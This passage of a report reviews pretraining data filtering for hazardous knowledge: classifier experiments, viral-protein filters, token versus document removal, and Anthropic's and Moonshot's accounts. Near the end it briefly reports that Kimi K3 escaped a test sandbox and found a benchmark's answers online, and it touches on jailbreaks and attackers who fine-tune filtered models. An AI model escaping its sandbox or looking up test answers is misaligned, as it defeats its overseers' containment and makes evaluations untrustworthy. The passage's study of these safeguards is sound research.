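The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The researchers compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

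Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier and trained models on three filtered versions. One version used this classifier alone, one added the name list to flag more documents, and one added the prompted classifier as a second step. The name list did not consistently improve the filtering. With the prompted classifier, filtering failed completely, and the model's score on the harmful questions rose slightly.

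Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples convey the boundary of harm better than written rules do. The synthetic test may also have been unusually easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because versions of the same model wrote every document and each document answered a single exam question. On a real web page, the hazardous passage may be one paragraph among fifty, and a real paper may fall between ordinary virology and weapons research. The researchers never tried the prompted classifier as the only filter, so the experiment does not show how well it would have worked alone. But the results do show that a high score on synthetic documents is a poor reason to choose a filter, and training a small model on the filtered text is a more direct test.

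### Natural science suffers first

Chen and colleagues varied each filter's threshold and compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones. When a filter removed too much text, performance fell most in natural science, measured by MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The team therefore judged the three filters by how much harmful knowledge each removed for a given loss in natural science, and chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

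This filter caused no apparent harm to performance on prose, code, natural science or MMLU as a whole. Mathematics scores fell at some thresholds and rose at others. These swings are probably noise, because any harm from removing weapons text should grow as the filter removes more. At a threshold of 0.939, the filter cut the harmful score by a third, and none of the benign scores fell significantly.

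Filtering could substantially reduce a model's natural-science ability without a statistically significant drop in its score. MMLU has 757 chemistry and biology questions. Suppose the unfiltered model answered 40% of them correctly, which is plausible for a model that scored 33.7% on WMDP. The standard error of a paired comparison is then about 1.8 points, and the smallest drop that one pair of models can reliably reveal is 5 points, a third of the 15 points above chance. If filtering removed a third of the measurable natural-science ability, the same share as in the harmful subjects, the comparison would still miss the loss one time in five. It would miss a loss of one fifth more than half the time.

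Testing several thresholds makes a real loss easier to detect, because it should show up as a trend even if no single result is significant. But Chen and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold of 0.939 from the same results they report. A result chosen because it looks favourable tends to have been helped by noise, so a new pair of models trained at that threshold might do slightly worse.

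The scores for prose and code are more sensitive, because they measure prediction error on every token. A 1% rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.99, which is hard to tell from 1 on a chart, but it is the same rise in prediction loss, from 2.00 to 2.01, that took about 10% more compute to offset in the earlier example. "No drop" on these charts is therefore good evidence against serious damage to prose and code, but it does not rule out a smaller decline that a developer would notice in a large training run.

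Chen and colleagues combined chemistry and biology in one score, so a loss in chemistry alone would look smaller than it was. Neither they nor O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about hacking, so their results provide little evidence about how a cybersecurity filter would affect ordinary programming.

### Viral proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on these strings much as an ordinary language model trains on text. The training program hides some letters, and the model predicts them from the rest. Biologists use the trained model for tasks such as estimating how a mutation would affect a protein, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

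Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The group, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained 23 models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The next removed families that infect any animal, plant or other complex organism (0.26%), and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones (4.8% in total).

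The table shows the effect of filtering out all viruses. Prediction loss is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The last column shows how closely the model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Parameters | Rise in prediction loss on viral proteins | Change in agreement on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
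| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Filtering changed prediction loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and agreement on mutations by less than 0.009. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest models, agreement on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. On non-viral mutations, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231.

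Maiwald and colleagues used an equivalence test to rule out a change of more than 0.02 nats on non-viral proteins. That is about 1% of their 650-million-parameter model's non-viral loss of 1.97 nats. With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, making up for a 1% rise in loss would take about 22% more compute, although protein models may have a different exponent. In a second test, on nearly 250,000 non-viral sequences, the 650-million-parameter model with the widest filter was only 0.002 nats worse than the unfiltered one, equivalent to about 2% more compute on the same assumption. The model with the all-virus filter was very slightly better than the unfiltered one.

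The widest filter resembles a text filter that removes too much, since more than four-fifths of the sequences it removed were not viral. These 1.9 million non-viral sequences resemble viral ones but make up only about 4% of all non-viral proteins, and the test sets do not measure them separately. If the prediction loss on such proteins had risen by 0.05 nats, the non-viral average would have risen by only 0.002, the same as the measured difference. The average could therefore hide worse performance on proteins that resemble viral ones, just as an overall MMLU score can hide worse performance in biology.

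When the narrower filters removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter models got worse mainly on those families and changed little on the viruses that stayed in the training data. The largest apparent exceptions were families with few test sequences, so their estimates are noisy.

Loss rose much more on some viruses' proteins than on others. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise among families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models had predicted retroviral proteins best, so filtering had the most room to worsen those predictions. At 650 million parameters, loss on influenza A rose by only 0.008 nats, equal to the largest change on non-viral proteins.

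In a third test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. At 3 billion parameters, the all-virus filter lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 points and raised it on non-viral proteins by 0.6 points. Maiwald and colleagues report both changes as highly significant, but they trained only one model of each kind, and their significance test accounts for variation between proteins, not between training runs. At 650 million parameters, the change on non-viral proteins ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 points across the four filters, so the 0.6-point gain could easily be due to chance.

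This is the best evidence of the three that a filter can remove one domain with almost no effect on the rest. But proteins are much easier to separate than text. A public database lists the organism each protein comes from, so the researchers did not need a classifier to guess the source of a sequence. A model can also learn to predict human or bacterial proteins without seeing viral ones. But a virology paper also contains immunology, statistics and laboratory methods, so a model that never trains on it misses those too.

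Maiwald and colleagues count worse predictions on any viral protein as a success. But the two widest filters also removed data on phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. A biologist who uses the filtered model to study phages or design a vaccine would also get worse predictions.

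## Choosing how much to cut, and in what units

A developer has to choose a filter's threshold before knowing what abilities the model will lose. To measure these losses, Rathi and Radford trained many small models on the same corpus, filtered at different thresholds. They also tested whether it is better to remove whole documents or only the offending words.

### Removing medicine while keeping biology

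The models were too small to hold much information about weapons, so Rathi and Radford removed medical text instead and treated biology as the adjacent domain. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry, pregnancy or health policy. The filter should remove an article on how antibodies attack a virus but keep one on a city's vaccination campaign.

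The corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. In early trials on the unselected version, even the largest models did poorly on the relevant exams. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which uses compute efficiently.

Labelled documents are easy to get, but nobody has labelled the individual medical words in web pages. Rathi and Radford made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second condition captures the whole phrase "insert the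 catheter" instead of only "catheter". They then used these labels to train a classifier that took much less compute to run and could score the whole corpus.

### Three ways to treat one sentence

Suppose a page of local history contains the sentence "The baker died of septic shock in 1911, and his widow sold the shop." The classifier marks "septic shock" as medical.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
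|---|---|---|
| Document removal | All of the page or none of it | Every word, if the page stays |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "septic shock" |
| Placeholder | "The baker died of [blank] [blank] in 1911, and his widow sold the shop." | Every word except the blanks |

Document removal depends on the score of the whole page. This page would probably stay, and the model would learn a little about septic shock from it. With loss masking, the training program ignores the model's errors on the two medical words, so those errors don't change the weights. But the words remain in the model's input when it predicts "in 1911", and it may learn something about them as context. The placeholder prevents this by removing the words from the input, but it leaves the sentence incomplete.

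Many documents contain a little medical text. According to the token classifier, only about 23% of documents have no medical tokens, and 37% are more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so have some medical tokens, but at most a tenth, and a document filter has to keep or discard each of these documents whole. Filtering by document also removes non-medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the sparse autoencoder labels.

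### Reading the trade-off curve

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They plotted each model's prediction loss on biology papers on the horizontal axis and its loss on medical papers on the vertical axis. Removing more text raises the medical loss, as intended, but also raises the biology loss, which is an unwanted side effect. The slope of the curve shows how much medical ability the filter removes for each unit of biology ability lost. A better method has a curve that lies higher and further to the left.

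At every level of damage to the model's medical capability, token filtering harmed its biology capability less than document filtering did, because it could remove the medical parts of a flagged document and keep the rest.

The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The paper's text reports no noticeable loss on the benign subjects, but a caption says that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect other sciences or the humanities. MMLU has only 454 biology questions, so a slight drop could be noise.

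Glarou and Jaggi repeated much of this setup with their own classifiers and used a more sensitive measure. They recorded the probability the model gives to each token of the correct answer when it sees only the question. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose, in nats, compared with an unfiltered model. A rise of 0.7 means the average probability of each correct token halved. The document filter removed 20% of all tokens, and the token filter hid 15%, or 20% in the largest model.

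| Parameters | Unit removed | General web text | Biology answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Documents | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| | Tokens | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | Documents | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| | Tokens | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | Documents | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| | Tokens | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1,030 million | Documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
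| | Tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

Both methods clearly harmed biology. Like the cloze scoring described earlier, this measure probably exaggerates how much knowledge the models lost. But the loss on the rest of MMLU rose by no more than 0.16 in any of these models, so the damage was concentrated in subjects close to the target.

These results are less favourable to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's curve. Token filtering hurt both medicine and biology about twice as much as document filtering did. At every size, the harm to biology was between a quarter and just over a third of the harm to medicine, and the ratio was almost the same for both methods. However, the document filter had already caught nearly all the medical documents. Most of the remaining medicine must have been scattered through pages on other subjects, and removing those pages too would have sacrificed far more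 biology for each bit of medicine removed. Token filtering seems to hurt medicine more while harming biology in roughly the same proportion, which document filtering could probably not match.

Token filtering makes the model slightly worse at general text, as the general-text column shows, while document removal does not. When documents are removed, the freed training time goes to other pages, and the model gets slightly better at them. Hidden tokens still take up space in training, but the model learns nothing from them. If the unfiltered loss was about 3, which is a guess, a rise of 0.03 is 1%. Offsetting that would take about 22% more compute under the earlier assumptions. Glarou and Jaggi trained one model of each kind, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but it appeared at all four model sizes.

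### What each further slice removes

Glarou and Jaggi also report their document classifier's precision and recall at the strictest and loosest thresholds. For the threshold in between, which has the highest F1 score, the precision and the share removed follow from their other figures. The last column is based on the assumption that medical and other documents are about equally long.

| Share of corpus removed | Recall | Precision | Harmless text removed, as a share of the corpus |
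|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 94% | 0.3% |
| About 11% | 85% | About 72% | About 3% |
| 20% | 99% | 45% | 11% |

To decide whether to lower a filter's threshold, a developer should look at the documents between the old threshold and the new one, not at the average over everything removed. When the filter removes 20% of the corpus, 45% of what it removes is medical, but most of those medical documents were already gone when it removed 11%. Going from 11% to 20% removes another 1.3% of the corpus that is medical and another 8% that is not, or about six non-medical documents for every medical one. Going from 5% to 11% removes fewer than one non-medical document for every medical one.

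F1 weights a missed medical document and a wrongly removed harmless one roughly equally. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers, and Rathi and Radford used F1 to set the threshold in most of their experiments. But a developer worried about weapons would not accept leaving 15% of the target documents in the training data just because that threshold gives the highest F1. Glarou and Jaggi chose the 20% cut for this reason.

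The share of text to remove is also hard to carry over from one project to another. Judging by the figures in the table, about 9% of FineWeb-Edu is medical, while Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of it. Glarou and Jaggi had adopted nearly the same written definition of medicine, so most of the difference must come from how the two classifiers applied it. Removing 20% would be a very cautious cut for Glarou and Jaggi, at about twice their medical share, but only slightly more than Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged.

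A developer can also cut more by filtering out whole related subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology from models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, 3.7% of all tokens. Their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, which contain a good deal of biology. The strict filter removed more biological knowledge, but it damaged those three related subjects so much that the weak filter offered a better trade-off between removing biology and preserving them. General subjects such as history improved slightly under both filters because they got a larger share of the training. The strict filter added only modest protection against relearning biology. The strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to catch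 up with an unfiltered one, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model.

How imprecise a filter can be depends on what happens to the text it flags. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety classifier with a threshold set to miss as little as possible. A second check of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe confirmed the rating for 2.7% and found 61% to be benign, including source code, safety data sheets and spam. False alarms did little harm in that project because the researchers kept the flagged documents and added short reflections to them. A developer who deleted every document with that rating would discard mostly benign text.

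### What wrong labels do

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford made the labels worse on purpose. They flipped each label with a fixed probability, so that some medical tokens became harmless and some harmless ones medical. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r the chance of a flip, then

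error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

At an accuracy of 0.89, flipping one label in twenty raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. A small increase from a low error rate made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less. This is probably because a good filter lets very little medical text through. If 1% of it gets through and flipping lets through another 5%, the model trains on six times as much medical text as before, while the amount of other text hardly falls.

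Shilov and colleagues found the same when they tried to filter the Spanish out of a set of English and Spanish children's stories. The model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. A language may be an extreme case, because a model can learn the same grammar from every page. A particular laboratory method might appear in only a handful of documents, so a missed document would matter only if it was one of those.

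Random flips also differ from real mistakes, which tend to cluster in particular kinds of text, such as lecture transcripts. Random flips let a little of every topic through the filter, while a systematic error could let through all of one topic. Nobody has tested which is worse for a hazardous subject.

### Making up for a poor classifier

A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower the threshold so that it removes more text. Suppose a poor classifier has to remove half of the corpus to catch 99% of the medical text. The model then trains on 1% of the medical text and about half of everything else. A large enough model can learn most of biology from half of the biology pages, but it can't learn much medicine from 1% of the medical pages.

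Rathi and Radford tested this idea with loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters. Aggressive filters brought the models closer to the ideal combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, provided the models were large enough. The filters also made the models worse at everything. The argument for aggressive filtering therefore assumes that the developer can afford a larger model to make up for the lost text; on a fixed budget, the developer has to accept a weaker model.

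Removing text may hurt model performance more as training runs grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied quality filters, which remove text that is repetitive, badly written or not in English. They trained models for many passes over a small sample of the web and over five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, because the discarded pages contained something useful that a model could learn with enough compute. All five filters removed about half of the text or more, so a safety filter that removes 10% should hurt performance much less. But a developer who has already used all the available text has no new text to replace what the filter removes.

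Improving the classifier avoids this loss. When Rathi and Radford removed exactly 20% of tokens with classifiers of different quality, the more accurate ones reduced medical knowledge with less harm to other subjects. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences filtered only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. This matters for hazardous subjects, because an expert can judge whether a paper is dangerous much faster than they can mark which of its words are.

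Delaying the filter is a poor way to keep more text. When filtering began 40% of the way through the training run, it was about ten times less effective, measured in compute, than filtering from the start.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30.

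These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Cutting compute by a factor of 30 then corresponds to shrinking a model from 1.8 billion parameters to about 330 million, and a factor of 7,000 to about 22 million. No unfiltered model in the comparison is that small, so the second figure depends on extending the line, as explained earlier.

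The gap between 30 and 7,000 probably overstates the difference in knowledge too, because unfamiliar medical words raise the loss even if the model understands the subject. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their experiments by adjusting how likely each word is overall before measuring the loss. Rathi and Radford computed the slowdown from the raw loss. They acknowledge that this measure favours loss masking, and they added exams and written answers as a fairer test.

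The difference was still clear in the written answers. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with document filtering listed Salmonella and other germs in food, which is wrong but on topic. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, gives two sets of results for answers like these, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. In the text, token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent, while a caption gives factors of up to 20 and 3. Neither figure deserves much weight, because when very few answers are correct, a few more or fewer can double the factor.

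A growing slowdown also doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Suppose the unfiltered loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the filtered loss in proportion to C^(−β), where C is compute and β is smaller than α. Then

equivalent unfiltered compute ∝ C^(β/α)

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, then 100 times more compute makes the slowdown 10 times larger. The filtered model still gets better at medicine, matching an unfiltered model trained with 10 times more compute than the one it matched before. For a developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of dangerous skill, this improvement may matter more than the larger slowdown.

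Glarou and Jaggi's results are consistent with this. Their document filter raised the loss on medical answers by a nearly constant 1.24 to 1.39 nats in models from 113 million to 1 billion parameters. A constant gap in loss still means a growing slowdown in compute, because each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

### Would it hold for the largest models?

The largest model in Rathi and Radford's study took about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train. The biology models of O'Brien and colleagues took nearly 60 times as much, and commercial models take far more. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then worse, because very capable models can learn from the few samples that slip through the filter or that a search tool brings up.

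Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate classifiers, citing research on data poisoning in which the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly the same as models grow. The comparison is imperfect, because an attacker's documents all teach the same behaviour, while the hazardous pages a filter misses may have little in common. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, larger models benefited even from documents with the words in random order, presumably because it helps to know which words occur together. Fragments that a filter leaves behind might help larger models in the same way. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and no published experiment settles it.

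Getting good labels is also difficult. Rathi and Radford's labels came from Gemma 2 9B and Claude Sonnet 4, both far more capable than the models the researchers trained. A company training its most advanced model has no stronger model to label the data. This probably matters less for recognising topics, since a modest model can tell that a page is about anthrax. It becomes a serious problem if the developer wants to remove only the pages that would really help an attacker, because identifying them takes expert judgement.

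Medicine is also a much more common subject than weapons, which makes high precision easier to achieve. At the 20% cut, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier wrongly removed about 12% of the non-medical text. If the target made up 0.1% of the corpus instead of 9%, a classifier with the same error rates would still remove 12% of everything else, and less than 1% of what it removed would belong to the target. A weapons classifier should make fewer mistakes than this, because most pages, such as those about cookery or football, are unrelated to weapons. But a developer can't expect it to be as precise as the classifier in the medical experiments.

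The educational corpus probably has mixed effects. It has many clear explanations of biology, so a model can lose many biology pages and still learn the subject from the rest, which would make the collateral loss look small. But it also contains more medicine than the ordinary web, so the filter has more to remove. Ordinary web text has more slang, forum posts and pages on several subjects. Those pages should be harder for a document classifier and may increase the advantage of token filtering, though this has not been tested.

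### Picking the threshold

The developer should first decide how much loss in the adjacent domain is acceptable, because it is tempting to move that limit after seeing the results. The developer should then train small models at four or five thresholds and plot loss in the target domain against loss in the adjacent domain. The models have to be large enough to learn the adjacent subject, because otherwise the plot can't show how much filtering harms it. Reading about a hundred documents from between each pair of neighbouring thresholds then shows what the next cut would remove.

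The developer should choose the lowest threshold that keeps the adjacent loss within the limit, but stop earlier if the next slice of text contains almost nothing hazardous. If too much of the target is still in the corpus at that point, lowering the threshold further would remove more of it only by increasing the adjacent loss. A better classifier improves this trade-off, and filtering tokens instead of documents can remove hazardous passages from otherwise harmless pages. Before the full run, the developer should repeat the comparison at one larger size, using the text that will replace what was removed, because a threshold's benefits and harms both change with scale.

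## What developers of large models have reported

Companies that train the largest models could check whether these results hold at full scale, but they have published very little about it. Anthropic has explained why it decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published scores for a 2026 model with and without certain training data. Neither account shows how much benign ability was lost.

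### Anthropic's decision against relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, described the company's experience with filtering in a post on X in early 2026. Wei acknowledged the appeal of a model that would be of little use even to someone who jailbroke it or stole its weights. But removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities in those fields, and broader filters gave mixed results. Anthropic also tried to filter data that helps a model do its own research with tools, but decided that this did not give enough assurance against misuse.

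Those findings come from experiments, though Wei gave no figures. The rest of the post is forecast and judgement. Wei expected filtering to become less useful as models look things up instead of relying on what they learned in training. Wei also thought that a filter strong enough to make a model unhelpful to a weapon-maker would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Wei was not sure the lower risk would justify the loss to science. Anthropic does not seem to have built such a filter, so the loss of benign science is a prediction.

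Wei's "relatively small effects" may be much the same result that Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found in a 2025 experiment, where filtering removed a third of the measurable harmful knowledge. Whether a third is enough depends on how capable the model would have been without filtering. For example, if a developer can accept a score of 100 on some scale of dangerous ability, removing a third brings one model from 120 down to 80, which is under the limit, but brings a stronger model from 300 down to only 200.

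Anthropic does set a limit of this kind. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that crosses a capability threshold. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold for weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use them. After consulting biosecurity experts, the company concluded that most of the danger lay in help with long projects over repeated conversations, so it did not design the safeguards to block every commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

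A filter could therefore considerably lower a model's score on WMDP's factual questions without making the model much less helpful on a long project, especially if the model can look up the facts it is missing.

Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that check requests and answers. It uses fast ones to block dangerous exchanges as they happen and more powerful ones to search for jailbreaks afterwards. Wei considers classifiers easier to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. He still thinks filtering might suit subjects with little legitimate use, or papers on AI control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy AI system in check.

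### Was Claude Opus 4 filtered?

A commenter on Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already filtered weapons-related text for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and still could not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's documents clearly support the second half of this claim. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 states that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 and applied them as a precaution.

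There is little evidence for the first half. Anthropic's description of the training data mentions several filtering methods, including deduplication and classification, but not what the classifiers were meant to detect. Its table of ASL-3 deployment measures doesn't include data filtering either, but the table lists safeguards around a finished model, so it might omit filtering even if Anthropic had used it.

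Even if the commenter is right, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a filter failed or whether it reduced a more dangerous model to a borderline one, because there is no unfiltered Opus 4 to compare against. Anthropic describes a single mix of training data for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and found that Opus 4 did substantially better on weapons-related tests. If both models had the same filter, it did not prevent that difference.

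### What Moonshot removed

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of nearly 3 trillion parameters built on the earlier Kimi K3. According to Maier's summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced this to security-related text in mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining run, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

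Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash.

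All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

If each score is the share of tasks solved, the test had 21 tasks, a multiple of 21, or more than 200. The simplest explanation is that there were 21 and the model solved two fewer without the security data. That could easily be chance, because if two equally good versions disagree on two tasks, both disagreements favour the same version half the time. With 42 tasks the difference would be four, and all four disagreements would still favour the same version one time in eight.

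K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 is much too large to be chance. On a test of 21 tasks, it solved 12 more than K3 when Moonshot left security material in the training data, and 10 more when Moonshot removed it. That material therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot may have missed some of the relevant data, but general training in programming probably explains most of the rest. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails and keep trying, and any good programming agent needs the same skills.

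A harder test might have shown a larger effect. A model that solves 19 of 21 tasks is close to the maximum score, so the test cannot measure how well it would do on harder tasks. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If every task were equally hard, success rates of 90.5% and 81.0% within three attempts would correspond to 54% and 43% on a single attempt.

News coverage, such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), emphasised the reduction, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot said it aimed only to keep the release from extending what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's own scores, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it, but each margin was one task out of 21.

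Moonshot's result is also weak evidence about pretraining filters. K3.1 Pro and K3 share a base model, and Maier doesn't mention anything being removed from the main pretraining run, where the model could have learned much about security. Rathi and Radford's delayed filter was much less effective than one applied from the start, and Moonshot removed data even later.

### Ordinary programming and defensive security

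K3.1 Pro is strong at programming. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored about 56%.

None of these scores measures collateral loss, because that requires comparison with a version trained without the removal. K3 is a poor substitute for that version because K3.1 Pro also had much more reinforcement learning. The 5-point gain in the programming score could, for example, combine an 8-point gain from the extra training with a 3-point loss from the removal. A 3-point loss in programming would matter to many more users than a slightly weaker ability to write exploits.

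A loss is most likely in defensive security. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review. These teams need a model that can find flaws, which is also the first step of an attack. The removal hurt defenders if it made K3.1 Pro worse at finding flaws, but much less if it only made the model worse at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

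Moonshot's test cannot distinguish a loss of skill at finding flaws from a loss of skill at exploiting them. It gave the model a hint and counted only working exploits, so it probably measured exploiting more than finding. Asking both versions to find and repair flaws in code would measure what defenders lost. Moonshot has already trained both versions, so this test would take little extra work.

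### The details O'Brien asked for

Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology experiments described earlier, welcomed Wei's account but thought that the field needed more evidence before changing its view of filtering. He asked several questions that Wei's post had left open:

- Had Anthropic run these experiments, or had it extrapolated from simpler ones?
- Was the filter a simple word list or a system with several stages?
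- How much adjacent knowledge did the models lose for a given drop in dangerous ability?
- Did the company replace the removed documents with benign ones from the same field, or try to repair the damage with further training on safe text?
- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or did experts design longer tasks for agents?

The answers would change what Wei's findings mean. A good classifier might work even if a word list failed. A loss of ordinary biology would be less worrying if extra biology text could restore it. If the filtered models still did well on textbook questions, the filter had probably missed much of the relevant text. If they did well only on long tasks with a search tool, the filter might have removed the facts and the models looked them up.

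O'Brien has also described OpenAI's filtering results as negative, and in 2025 he found them hard to reconcile with the positive results from his own team and from Chen and colleagues. "Negative" could mean that the model kept the dangerous ability despite the filtering or that it lost too much benign ability. Another developer would need to know which happened, because the first would be a reason to filter more and the second a reason to filter less.

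A large company could afford to publish a matched comparison. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien's team trained would cost about $31,000, assuming a price of two dollars per chip-hour. Another participant in the discussion put the cost of a similar run at about $20,000. Comparisons at several model sizes would be more useful because they could show whether filtering works less well on stronger models, but they would cost far more. O'Brien said in early 2026 that a lack of computing power had delayed such a study.

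### Looking up what was removed

A model with a search tool can look up what the filter removed, and a capable agent may find a way to search even without permission. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online.

Some critics conclude that filtering is redundant because a developer would still have to stop the model from using dangerous information it finds, either by training it not to or by monitoring what it does. They argue that if those measures work, they would also protect an unfiltered model.

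This argument depends on the other measures working reliably and on the developer being able to keep them in place. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor every conversation. But a developer can't monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so filtering the pretraining data may be one of the few safeguards left. Even on a monitored service, filtering could make the model less useful to someone who gets past the monitor.

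O'Brien and colleagues tested defences against users who put the filtered information in the prompt. Adding a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects gave some protection, but none of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

In 2025 they played down this weakness, reasoning that an attacker with a search tool could read the same pages directly, so the model would add little. By autumn 2026 O'Brien had changed his mind because agents had become far more useful. He wrote that although he can program, agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. An agent could similarly plan the work and correct mistakes for an attacker who already has the right papers.

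O'Brien now worries that the original paper was too optimistic. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and he wants developers of open-weight models to invest in safeguards that survive tampering. His view of the limits of filtering is now closer to Wei's, but he still thinks open-weight developers should do more to prevent misuse.

### Working out what was removed

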